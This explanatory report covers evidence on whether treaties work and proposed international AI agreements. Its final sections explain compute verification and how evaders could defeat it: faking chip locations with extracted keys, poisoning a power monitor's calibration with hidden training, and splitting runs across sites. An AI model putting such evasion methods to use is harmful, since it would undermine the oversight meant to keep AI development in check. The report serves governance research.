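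## What statistical studies of treaties find

Statistical studies compare many countries or agreements at once, which makes it harder to pick only the cases that suit an argument. But governments choose which treaties to join, so it is hard to tell what a treaty changed.

### More than 200 evaluations of treaties

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) reviewed this research across many fields in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. They screened 24,096 records from 11 databases, found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects, and pooled the results of the 82 better ones.

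Only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect overall. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that some of these treaties may simply have had too little rigorous study. They report that the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade had two of the largest beneficial social effects, including a reduction in child labour. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst record, including an increase in child labour. They suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit, knowing they will face little penalty for a breach.

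To compare results as different as child labour and trade flows, the team converted each to a z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its margin of uncertainty. This score rises with the amount of data as well as the size of the effect. If a treaty cuts violations by 2 percentage points with an uncertainty of 1 point, it scores 2. With four times as much data, the uncertainty falls to about half a point and the same cut scores 4. Governments record trade every year in great detail, so the strong results for trade treaties may partly reflect better data.

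The team also compared four design features of treaties outside trade and finance. Treaties with enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, did better. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. In Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, Poirier describes enforcement as a sanction that a court, committee or other legal authority delivers. The team had planned the comparison in advance in a published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, so it probably did not search for a striking result afterwards.

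This is the best statistical evidence that punishment matters, but it is little help in deciding who should punish, because Poirier's definition would cover both WTO retaliation by an injured country and fines from the European Commission. The result for oversight does not show that inspectors are useless, because a committee that reads governments' reports is also a form of oversight, and it learns far less than an inspector who takes samples inside a plant.

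The review also found the largest effects when researchers measured from the date of signing, much smaller effects from ratification, and none from the date a treaty took effect, Hoffman writes in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. He takes this as a sign that treaties work by changing norms. If so, the finding weakens the case for national enforcement, because regulators and courts usually get their powers only after ratification. But governments may also sign soon after changing course for other reasons, and researchers would then credit the treaty with a decision that came before it.

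### When the willing join

Suppose 100 countries could join a treaty that bans a weapon. The 60 with little interest in the weapon join and the 40 that are tempted by it stay out, so the treaty changes no country's behaviour.

| Group | Countries | Would comply without the treaty | Comply with the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 60 | 57 | 57 |
| Non-members | 40 | 10 | 10 |

Suppose a treaty has no effect on compliance, but the states that join it were already inclined to comply. If members comply 95 percent of the time and non-members 25 percent, a researcher who compares only those two rates would wrongly credit the treaty with a gain of 70 percentage points. Statisticians call this selection bias. Downs and colleagues had it in mind when they warned that good compliance may only mean that a treaty asks for little.

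Selection can also hide a treaty's success. Imagine that 20 countries join a human rights treaty, perhaps because donors press them to, and that 16 of them practise torture. The treaty reduces that number to 12. Another 20 countries, two of which practise torture, see no need to join. Members now look far worse than non-members, because 60 percent of them practise torture against 10 percent of non-members, even though the treaty helped.

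Researchers cannot assign treaties to countries at random, as a medical trial assigns a drug to patients. Instead, they compare members with similar non-members, or try to estimate the influence of countries' motives, which they cannot observe. Two teams tried these methods on the same rule and reached opposite conclusions.

### The dispute over an IMF rule

Countries that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions, such as imports. The IMF does not directly reward countries that accept or punish those that don't. In 2000 Beth Simmons found that acceptance made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions, after allowing for differences in economic conditions. She argued that governments risk more damage to their reputations if they impose restrictions after promising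 in a treaty not to.

Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed the same data, which cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. She found that the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent over roughly the four years before they signed. The IMF usually urged countries to sign only once they had removed most restrictions, so in her view the rule mainly screened out those that were not ready.

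Her statistical model is designed to account for hidden motives, such as a new government's belief in open markets. One equation predicts which countries sign, and two more predict which impose restrictions, one for signatories and one for the rest. If countries that are keener to sign than predicted are also more reluctant to impose restrictions than predicted, a hidden motive probably explains both. For signatories, the correlation between these unexplained differences was −0.53, which is fairly strong. With hidden motives accounted for, signing reduced the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country lifted them, and by almost nothing later.

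Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen its members and constrain them. A government that joins in good faith may still want to break its word in a later crisis. A government may also reform before signing so that it can keep its promise, in which case the treaty deserves some credit for that reform too.

They also found a technical fault in the model. To help predict whether a country had signed, it used a variable that marked the years after signature, which already revealed whether the country had signed. When they removed only the correction for hidden motives, the estimated effect for countries one year past their last restriction rose just from about 13 points to 16. Most of the gap between the two studies therefore came from other choices, especially how each allowed for the time since a country last had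 restrictions.

Simmons and Hopkins preferred matching. For each of 66 countries that signed, they looked for another that had imposed restrictions equally often in the previous four years and was similar in income, trade and other respects. They found matches for between 42 and 47 of the 66.

| Method | Estimated reduction in the chance of restrictions |
|---|---|
| Simple comparison of signatories with the rest | 50 points |
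| Simmons's original model | Up to 27 points |
| The same model with von Stein's treatment of time | 12 points |
| Von Stein's model | 13 points at first, then almost none |
| Matching by Simmons and Hopkins | 24 points in the year after signing |

Simmons and Hopkins were right that their critic had attributed too much to selection. But their reply shows that Simmons's figure falls by more than half under another reasonable treatment of time. Their matched estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 4 to 43 points. It also assumes that matched countries do not differ in hidden ways, which was the point in dispute. They used GATT membership and openness to foreign capital as signs of a government's commitment to free markets, which helps but cannot rule out hidden differences.

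Even a 12-point reduction would be worth having, because it means a country's chance of going back to restrictions fell from 24 to 11 percent even though no agency could punish it for doing so. Von Stein thinks an international body can instead encourage reform and discourage countries from joining before they are ready. An AI body could similarly refuse to admit a country until it had a working regulator. That would not guarantee later compliance, since restrictions became somewhat more common about two years after countries signed Article VIII.

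### Did the Non-Proliferation Treaty reduce weapons programmes?

Selection is a bigger worry for the NPT, because a country that doesn't want a bomb loses little by joining. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reviews 13 statistical studies. Six found that members were less likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons, and seven found mixed results or no clear link.

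In a 2016 article, *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for selection into the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. Each observation was one country in one year. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty, then matched members with non-members of similar likelihood and circumstances. Non-members had a 6.65 percent annual probability of pursuing nuclear weapons, nearly six times the 1.14 percent for members.

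That effect is large, and only quite large hidden differences between the two groups could reverse it, but such differences may exist. Governments that want a bomb have strong reasons to hide it, so researchers cannot easily match countries on the motive that matters most. Few countries have sought nuclear weapons, and historians still disagree about when some programmes began and ended, so changing a few dates can alter the result. CSIS calls the study the most credible statistical answer so far, but doubts that statistics can ever fully answer the question.

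Even if the whole effect is real, the study cannot show how much of it is due to the IAEA's inspectors and how much to the treaty's other benefits and penalties.

### Blacklists and national laws

The Financial Action Task Force's lists are a useful test of whether pressure works without a supranational agency. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, Morse (2019) concluded that listing led countries to change their laws. She credits pressure from banks and investors, which should work best when markets trust the Task Force's judgement and the listed country needs foreign capital.

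FATF does not choose countries at random either. It lists those with weak laws, which have the most room to improve, and some would have reformed anyway, so comparing listed with unlisted countries tends to overstate the effect of listing. The comparison also tends to understate it, because a country that passes a law to avoid being listed is counted as an unlisted country that improved without pressure.

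Results in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, a conference paper that Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021) describe as work in progress, cast doubt on the idea that market pressure makes listed countries comply. Listing may still change laws, for example because ministers find it embarrassing or because it comes with a clear plan and deadlines. This matters for AI because embarrassment could work even on countries too rich for market pressure to hurt.

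Outside pressure can also hurt people who broke no rule. In *International Institutions and Spillover Effects*, Morse (2020) studied banking rules that large economies adopted after the 2008 financial crisis. She used a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries mainly from the size of their economies and the distance between them. International financial cooperation was associated with significant falls in exports, because banks became less willing to finance trade with weaker economies. This is a correlation, but it suggests that a system of AI certificates could cut poor countries off from useful services.

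### Do strict checks put governments off?

An inspectorate can achieve little if governments refuse to join the treaty that provides for it. Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Sealed*, looked for signs of such refusal in a database of 128 arms control agreements. They compared each treaty's ratification gap, the share of signatories that never ratified it, with the number of verification methods it contains.

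The study found no significant relationship between verification and the size of the gaps, though treaties with more verification had, if anything, slightly smaller gaps. Compliance procedures, dispute procedures and the number of parties made no clear difference either. The study concludes from individual cases, such as the two-thirds rule in the US Senate, that domestic politics matters more.

The study is encouraging for supporters of inspection, but it was the product of a two-day research event, and a few agreements account for most of the gap. It also covers only agreements that governments finished, so it leaves out the clearest cases of governments refusing inspectors. For example, the inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention never opened for signature, so it has no ratification gap. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that AI companies, unlike armies, can move to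 a country with looser rules.

### What the numbers can settle

Treaties seem to work better when a breach has consequences, which is the most useful finding for choosing between national enforcement and an agency. It counts against an AI agreement that relies on published reports alone. It is not evidence for a supranational agency over states that punish each other, because none of these studies compares the two. There are also too few such agencies for a good comparison, and the strongest ones are in the European Union, whose members were unusually willing to share power.

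Statistics help least with arms control. The sample is small, and Hoffman and colleagues excluded treaties between only two countries. This leaves out the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty and New START, which are among the closest precedents for a deal between the United States and China.

Small samples make chance hard to rule out. Suppose researchers compared ten arms treaties that had inspectors with ten that didn't, and found that one treaty with inspectors had failed and three without them had. If four failures fell at random among the 20 treaties, the group with inspectors would have one or none about 29 percent of the time, so chance could plausibly explain the difference.

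Secrecy is a worse problem than a small sample because it can bias the result in either direction. Suppose ten of 100 members of a weapons ban cheat, and ten of 100 non-members build the same weapon. Non-members have less to hide, so all ten of their programmes are known. If half the members' programmes stay secret, the treaty appears to have halved the number of weapons programmes even though it prevented none. If the members then hire good inspectors who find all ten, the treaty will look less effective than before. A researcher who counted proven breaches of the Biological Weapons Convention in 1988 would have missed the Soviet programme.

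## What proposed AI agreements leave to states

No treaty yet limits the development of frontier models, but researchers and campaigners have drafted several that would. Even drafts with very strict international rules leave much of the enforcement to national governments.

### A halt run by Washington and Beijing

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, fears that artificial superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task) would kill everyone if anyone built it soon. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a halt that could last for decades, but acknowledges that the political will for it does not exist yet.

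Under the proposed agreement's 15 articles, each state would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval in advance, and smaller ones would need none. The upper limit is low enough that between 50 and 100 models had passed it by mid-2025, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024 that took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. People could go on using those models but could not retrain them with more than 10^23 operations.

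Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a common type of Nvidia AI chip, would have to be in a registered site within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. Owners would keep their chips and could still run permitted models on them. The number 16 comes from a simple calculation:

time for a run = operations needed ÷ (number of chips × operations per chip per second).

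Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 does roughly 10^15 useful operations per second, which gives the following times.

| H100 chips | Time to reach 10^22 operations | Time to reach 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours |
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 3 hours |

Someone with 16 hidden chips would need two years to break the ban, but a data centre with 100,000 chips could break it in an afternoon and finish a run 100 times bigger in about 12 days. The draft gives a state 24 hours to open a suspected site to inspectors, so an inspection prompted by an accusation could easily come too late. Scher and colleagues therefore want approval before a run and continuous monitoring of registered sites.

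The limits would also go out of date. Each year, developers have needed about a third as many operations as the year before to reach a given level of ability. If that continued, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take about 10^22 in a little over four years, and its developer would no longer need approval. Scher and colleagues would slow this by banning research into more efficient training, although they concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They would also let the head of a central technical body change the limits immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the agreement's Executive Council approved it.

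That Council would start with two members, the United States and China. Both would have to agree before it acts, and each could veto the technical body's decisions. Together they could amend the agreement without any other member's consent. A French company planning a medium-sized training run would have to show the technical body its code and data, then get written approval from an American inspector and a Chinese inspector on its premises. This would be an unusually strong supranational agency for France, but closer to the INF Treaty for the United States and China, since each would check the other and neither would answer to anyone else.

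### Who would carry out the halt

The technical body has no police, so national authorities would do much of the enforcement. They would have to find the chips on their territory, using sales records, electricity data and sometimes undercover operations, and update their register every 90 days. Each government would also need an agency to keep in touch with AI researchers and punish those who did forbidden work, and would have to pass any laws needed for this. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the American law that implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the precedent is imperfect because that law lets the president refuse an inspection.

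The draft includes one way for the Council to act without the home government's help. Chips might carry a mechanism that lets the Council switch them off remotely when it cannot verify how their owner is using them. International inspectors cannot remotely shut down a reactor or a chemical plant. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that secure versions of the mechanism would take two to five years to develop. They also mention, but do not adopt, a design in which the United States and China could each permanently disable the other's chips.

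A state accused of a breach has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation doesn't satisfy the accuser, the Council judges the case. Because the Council acts by consensus, the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself. Either could certainly block a short-notice inspection of its own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter, since blocking such an inspection takes the votes of three quarters of its Executive Council.

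If the Council cannot agree, members can act alone. Any member with credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence may take what the draft calls Protective Actions, from cyberattacks to air strikes. It doesn't need permission, but it should normally try sanctions and the Security Council first, and it must say publicly what would make it stop. Other members promise not to retaliate. The Council reviews the action afterwards, again by consensus. So if one of the two leading AI powers cheats, the other is left to judge and punish the breach, as it would be without a Council. The promise not to retaliate would also be hard to believe if American missiles had just hit a Chinese data centre.

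The withdrawal clause is stricter than the one North Korea used to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A state must give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment before leaving. A government determined to leave might well ignore that requirement, but the other states would at least have agreed in advance that they could act against it.

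*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets the same training limits but gives the decisions to an International Superintelligence Agency. Every member has a vote in the agency's conference. The agency's council has 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and none has a veto. A majority of the council can send inspectors to a suspected site. Agency staff approve training runs, but a run can go ahead if they neither reply nor ask for more time within 30 days. Staff share details of a run with other governments only if they find a breach, whereas under the MIRI version the United States and China see everything the technical body receives.

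Smaller countries would have more reason to trust this agency because it could rule against Washington or Beijing. But that power would give the two governments another reason to refuse it, besides having to give up the race for more capable AI. Scher and colleagues defend their two-member Council on the grounds that it reflects who holds power in AI and can adapt faster because fewer states have to agree. Their reading of the politics is sensible, but about 190 other countries would have to accept rules that two rivals can rewrite.

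### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, want AI development to continue under common safety standards. They propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies, much as aviation auditors assess national regulators. Domestic regulators would oversee the laboratories, which would keep trade secrets from foreign officials and allow a quick local response to violations. A country that could not afford its own monitoring could ask the organisation to do it.

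Member states would penalize uncertified countries through their own trade laws. They would refuse goods whose supply chains contain AI from an uncertified country, and they could stop selling that country advanced chips. Each state would normally rather leave a boycott to the others. Trager and colleagues address this by making enforcement a condition of certification, so a country that trades with an uncertified one can lose its own certificate.

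Suppose a country gains $3 billion a year from trade with an uncertified neighbour and would lose $20 billion if other members stopped trading with it. It will join a boycott of the neighbour if it thinks that continuing to trade carries more than a 15 percent chance of losing its certificate. States that wanted to avoid enforcing the rules would therefore have to agree to refuse together. Trager and colleagues are right that this is harder than quietly doing nothing, but it is possible, as the G7 showed when it exempted American companies from parts of the global minimum tax.

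The import ban may also be too broad to use. In 2023, relatively few products depended on frontier AI. By late 2026, programmers in many countries wrote software with American models. If the United States were uncertified, a strict ban on its AI would therefore cover a large share of the world's software and the products that contain it. Members are less likely to impose a larger penalty. Customs officers would also struggle to tell which AI had contributed to a product. Trager and colleagues recognise that supply chains can make AI products nearly impossible to examine unless regulators can rely on one another.

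Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes restricting trade only in advanced chips. An international agency would harmonise and monitor national rules, and a separate Secure Chips Agreement would stop countries without a certified regime from importing the chips. Because few companies make them, exporters can apply this rule more easily than customs officers can trace AI through a supply chain. The rule would put strong pressure on a country such as Brazil or Saudi Arabia but much less on the United States, which is home to Nvidia. The pressure on China would weaken as Chinese chip factories improved.

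Certification also excludes AI built under a state's direct authority for military or intelligence purposes. Trager and colleagues left it out because they expect arms control to take longer. A government could therefore keep its certificate while moving the most dangerous training into a defence programme. This gap mattered less when private companies did nearly all frontier work for civilian customers, but governments now treat the same models as security assets.

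*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a milder body that would set standards, help countries meet them, and possibly monitor whether they did. It would be easier to create than either certification scheme, but without a market penalty it would depend on governments wanting the help.

### National licences and the Chinese state

*A Narrow Path*, a plan by the campaign group ControlAI, would commit states to a set of rules by treaty and leave independent national regulators to apply them. The plan begins with a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models. It would ban AI systems that improve other AI systems or can escape their environments, and would require a licence for models above a certain size. The regulators could stop a training run, revoke a licence, have individuals prosecuted, and in extreme cases dissolve a company and auction its assets.

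Few regulators have such powers, and the plan also depends on their being independent of politicians. China's political system has no real place for an independent regulator, because its agencies answer to ministries and the Communist Party. They tend to enforce AI rules in bursts, when the leadership wants results. A Chinese regulator might follow the treaty faithfully at first, then gradually accept more incomplete reports about a favoured laboratory.

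A second difficulty is that local officials gain from growth and investment. During China's campaign against air pollution, which began in 2013, authorities in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect local industry. Enforcement improved once Beijing bypassed them by sending its own inspectors. Provincial officials could well offer similar protection to an AI laboratory that brought jobs and prestige.

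Laboratories could also evade licences, for example by training several models just below the size limit and merging them, or by buying chips on the grey market. As China's chip industry becomes more self-sufficient, Beijing will have less to lose by leaving the treaty.

China's civil nuclear industry suggests a more realistic model. Its regulators are not independent either, but they are technically competent, and international inspectors work alongside them. A treaty could require competent regulators and records that outsiders can check, and leave each country to organise its own ministries. Central inspection teams could stop local officials from shielding companies, at least where the central government wanted the rules enforced. The same requirements would be useful for the United States, where a president can also pressure regulators and states compete for data centres.

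### Where global plans depend on governments

The table sorts these proposals by who would carry out each function.

| Proposal | Sets and updates rules | Monitors compliance | Judges breaches | Punishes them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China, advised by a technical body | Each state at home; the technical body; American and Chinese inspectors | The United States and China, by consensus | Home state against firms and researchers; any member against a state |
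| *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty* | The agency's conference and council | Each state at home; the agency | The agency's council and conference | Home state against firms; members against a state |
| Trager and colleagues | An international organisation, from standards that states agree | National regulators, which the organisation checks | National regulators for firms; the organisation for states | National regulators against firms; members' trade laws against states |
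| Belfield | States, with an agency to harmonise their rules | National regulators, which the agency checks | National regulators for firms; the agency for states | National regulators against firms; chip exporters against states |
| *A Narrow Path*, first phase | States, by treaty | National regulators | National regulators | National regulators |

None of the five proposals would have an international official fine a company or arrest an engineer. Most are global because they set a common rule and include some outside check on whether states apply it. The MIRI draft goes furthest, because foreign inspectors can stop a particular run by withholding approval. But if a company ignored the inspectors, its own government would have to cut off the power, at least until chips with a remote switch exist.

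A few writers want a supranational regulator. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argues for an organisation with binding power to legislate, settle disputes and enforce its decisions. It reasons that states will sincerely want to cooperate because no single state can escape the changes AI will bring. It also acknowledges that military AI and some kinds of data mining touch on national security, where governments guard their autonomy. Six years later, the point about autonomy looks like a better prediction than the one about cooperation.

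In a 2024 paper, Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign policy institute, foresee a "regime complex" rather than a single body. This is a loose set of overlapping institutions with different members and tasks. WAICO, two UN bodies, the Finnish-Norwegian group and a channel between Washington and Beijing all appeared or were operating within the same few months of 2026, which fits that prediction well. If one of them fails, the others can carry on. But a government can choose the forum with the weakest requirements, and two bodies could reach opposite conclusions about the same incident.

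The leading American companies also start with national measures. In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. That month Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed three steps in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators would work inside laboratories, companies would coordinate the pace of development, and governments would then cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step, which it could take alone. The third step depends on governments, as do his requests to the Security Council.

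### Objections to a central body

Governments' most common objection is loss of sovereignty. Voters can remove a minister who regulates badly, but not the director of an international agency. Michael Kratsios made a version of this argument at the Security Council. The concern has some basis, since under the MIRI draft two foreign governments could change the rules for a company in Lyon.

Supporters of an agency can reply that most countries have little control over frontier AI to give up. If a model trained in California causes damage in Kenya, Kenya's sovereignty has not protected it, and a vote in an international body would give it some influence. This is a good argument for countries without large laboratories, but it has little force in the United States and China, whose consent matters most. Certification would require all countries to give up less control than an agency would, because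 each keeps its own regulator and can decide how to meet the standard.

Critics also expect international procedure to be too slow. Negotiators spent six years on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention without reaching an agreement, while AI laboratories release new models every few months. The *Tentative Draft* lets the agency's head change a limit immediately in an emergency. When the council has to approve a change, it has 24 hours to look for consensus before it takes a majority vote. But these procedures are faster because fewer governments have to consent, so each gain in speed strengthens the sovereignty objection. Trager and colleagues avoid part of this conflict between speed and sovereignty by leaving urgent action against a company to the national regulator.

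Capture can come from rival governments or from the industry itself. Trager and colleagues warn that states may try to use a monitoring organisation to gain access to leading laboratories' technology. Both MIRI-style drafts include measures to limit the information inspectors take away, but these only ease the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe between checking a site and exposing its secrets.

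Large companies could also shape international rules to suit themselves. They can supply the experts and afford the paperwork, and a list of approved training methods, such as the one in the MIRI draft, would favour firms that already use them. Companies lobby national regulators too, and a government has more reason than an international body to favour its own champion. But a captured world regulator could do more damage, because it could distort every market rather than just one.

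Strict rules would also prevent some useful inventions. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed halt would give up beneficial AI, although they would allow exceptions for areas such as medicine and self-driving cars. Most of that loss would come from the limit itself, since 50 national regulators enforcing a limit of 10^24 operations would block the same research as one agency. Separate national rules have an advantage when nobody knows which rule is best, because countries can try different ones and copy what works. This is a good way to regulate chatbots in schools, but it is much riskier for a system that could spread harm worldwide, because a failed experiment might hurt other countries before they could learn from it.

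### Objections to relying on states

The main worry about national enforcement is that governments will compete to be lenient. Trager and colleagues describe a race in which each state weakens its rules to help its own firms, and firms that face weak rules cut corners on safety. Defenders reply that a government also bears the consequences of accidents at home. They can add, as Trager and colleagues do, that companies already obeying strict rules often lobby for the same rules abroad so that competitors face equal costs. Trager and colleagues note that this incentive may have helped win American industry's support for the Montreal Protocol. Both pressures for strict rules are weakest when a government thinks a rival is about to overtake it.

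National rules also diverge unintentionally. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that countries differ even in how they write similar duties. A law may require developers to report incidents without specifying who receives the report, what triggers it, when it is due or what the consequences are for not reporting. Two countries could both claim to require reporting even if only one could punish a company for failing to report.

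The mapping also shows that Peru, Chile, France, Germany and Singapore rely only on absolute bans, while other countries permit some activities under conditions. A treaty written for one approach would be hard to fit into the law of countries that use the other. Only a handful of jurisdictions prohibit an AI capability in itself. Bans on harmful conduct are easier to base on existing law, but they apply to what someone does with a model, whereas the agreements discussed here are mostly meant to stop a dangerous model before anyone uses it. Many parliaments would therefore have to write a new kind of law.

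Trager and colleagues don't think this requires identical laws. Countries could meet the same minimum standard on threats to public safety while differing on matters such as privacy, as Europe and the United States already do. That seems right if the standard is specific. A requirement only to "report serious incidents" would still let national safety rules differ, but specifying who receives the reports, the deadline and the penalty would remove most of those differences.

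The lack of a trusted judge is harder to fix with better drafting. If an American regulator clears an American laboratory, Beijing has little reason to believe it, and Washington has just as little reason to believe a Chinese regulator that clears a Chinese one. The INF Treaty gives defenders of national enforcement a precedent, since the two Cold War superpowers kept its limits for about 20 years without a neutral judge. Those limits applied to missiles, which inspectors could count. A dispute over an AI model might instead depend on what a laboratory meant to test or whether a training method was new, and experts could honestly disagree about both.

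Under certification, an international organisation makes that judgement. Trager and colleagues propose that its board include technical experts and civil society representatives as well as governments. Other countries might trust the board's refusal to certify a major power more than a rival's accusation, but they would still have to decide whether to stop trading with that power.

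## Whether breaches of AI rules can be detected from outside

A certification board or a rival government needs evidence before it can accuse anyone of breaking an AI agreement. It has to know where the advanced chips are, what they are computing, and whether a laboratory tested a model before using it. Outsiders are fairly good at finding large computing sites, but to learn what happens inside, they need a person or device in the building, or at least a device on its power supply.

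### Finding the chips

A data centre with hundreds of thousands of AI chips uses about as much electricity as a small city. Scher and colleagues note that satellite images can show its power lines and waste heat. A state might disguise the site as another heavy user of electricity, so they suggest inspectors may have to visit every aluminium smelter to check that nobody has converted one into a data centre.

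Smaller sites are much harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites reliably reveal sites with at least 10,000 H100-class chips, which draw about 10 megawatts. The cooling towers at these sites look out of place beside such small buildings. A site with 1,000 chips has the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. The estimate comes from a single open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

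Whether satellites are good enough to detect breaches depends on the compute threshold. If an H100 does 10^15 useful operations per second, as Scher and colleagues assume, a cheat who wants to finish within 100 days needs one chip for about every 8.6 × 10^21 operations.

| Limit on a training run | H100 chips needed to reach it in 100 days | What satellite images would probably show |
|---|---|---|
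| 10^24 operations | About 120 | Nothing unusual |
| 10^25 operations | About 1,200 | An ordinary commercial building |
| 10^26 operations | About 12,000 | A recognisable data centre, unless someone hides it |
| 10^27 operations | About 120,000 | A very large site that is difficult to hide |

Satellites could therefore help enforce the limit of 10^27 operations in *A Narrow Path*, but would be nearly useless for the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24. Even under the higher limit, a state could split the work between several sites to avoid detection. Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that companies have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) on computers on different continents, using ordinary internet connections. It is unclear whether this method can keep up with frontier training.

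Following the chips from the factory may work better than searching for buildings. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines they require. Chips already sold are harder to track. Epoch AI, a research group, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten, who cite this count, think further work could trace many of the rest but would still leave about a million unaccounted for, and smuggling adds to the uncertainty.

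Inspectors could already confirm where declared chips are by counting the chips in a building and leaving cameras there. Servers at known locations could also check roughly where a chip is by sending it coded messages and timing its replies. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be no more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. Ansari reports an estimate that such a system would cost less than $1 million over several years, and considers the software version feasible soon. However, an owner who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its location.

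### Checking what the chips compute

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification for sites that use thousands of chips for months. The layers are largely independent, so a state that defeated one might still be caught by another.

| Layer | What it could reveal | How a state might defeat it | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Which programs and data a chip used | Tamper with chips, or build in a hidden flaw | Basic versions on sale; versions secure enough for a treaty still need research |
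| Taps on the network between chips | Traffic that doesn't match the declared work | Disguise the traffic or route it around the tap | Proposed, with outline designs |
| Power meters and other physical sensors | Training at a site that declared none | Change the rhythm of the work, or corrupt the calibration | Tested on single chips in 2026 |
| Whistleblowers | Hidden sites and false records | Rely on a few loyal staff | Usable now, with uncertain results |
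| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between accounts | Coach the staff | Usable now, with uncertain results |
| National intelligence | Any of the above | Keep the project secret | Already used to check other agreements |

The technical layers of verification mostly support keeping and checking records of chip use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how an operator would keep a register of everything its chips did. The verifier would rerun a sample of the declared work on a separate cluster that both sides trust, then check whether the chips had enough unexplained time for a breach.

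Suppose 1,000 H100s run for 30 days, which makes 720,000 chip-hours, and the verifier confirms 700,000 of them. The other 20,000 hours could supply at most

20,000 × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 operations per second = 7.2 × 10^22 operations.

The computation possible in the unexplained hours is well below a limit of 10^24 operations, so the verifier can rule out a breach at this site in that month without knowing what those hours were used for. The verifier would still have to add up the unexplained hours from other sites and months, because a cheat could split one training run across them.

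Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting how fast groups of chips can exchange data with chips and networks outside the group. A group of 128 chips might have a connection fast enough to answer users' questions but too slow to join a large training run. This could work with small changes to existing equipment, but it will become less useful as developers find ways to train models with less communication between chips.

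### Tests of power monitoring in 2026

In April 2026, Ansari found no published figures on how often power monitoring wrongly flags other computing work as AI training. Researchers have since begun to publish some.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 AI chip. He recorded the current during permitted work (sitting idle or running a finished model) and had software flag anything that looked different. The software detected all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among permitted work, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

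The test used a small model and a single chip, and it produced one false alarm, which is too few to establish a rate. At the same rate, a site with 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,000 false alarms an hour. A verifier could combine readings from many chips, but a real system would need a far lower false-alarm rate.

Kimpson describes two earlier tests, from 2026, in which software learned to recognise training from examples. Gargiulo and Kulp identified it with 97 percent accuracy and Rahman and Tajdari with 98 percent, but detection fell as low as 43 percent against some disguises that the software had not learned. Kimpson's approach avoids this problem because it learns only what permitted work looks like. But an operator who secretly trains a model during calibration can teach the monitor to ignore training. When Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples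 used to set the alarm level, the monitor missed one form of hidden training entirely, with no sign that anything was wrong. The verifier therefore needs a way to confirm what the chip is doing during calibration.

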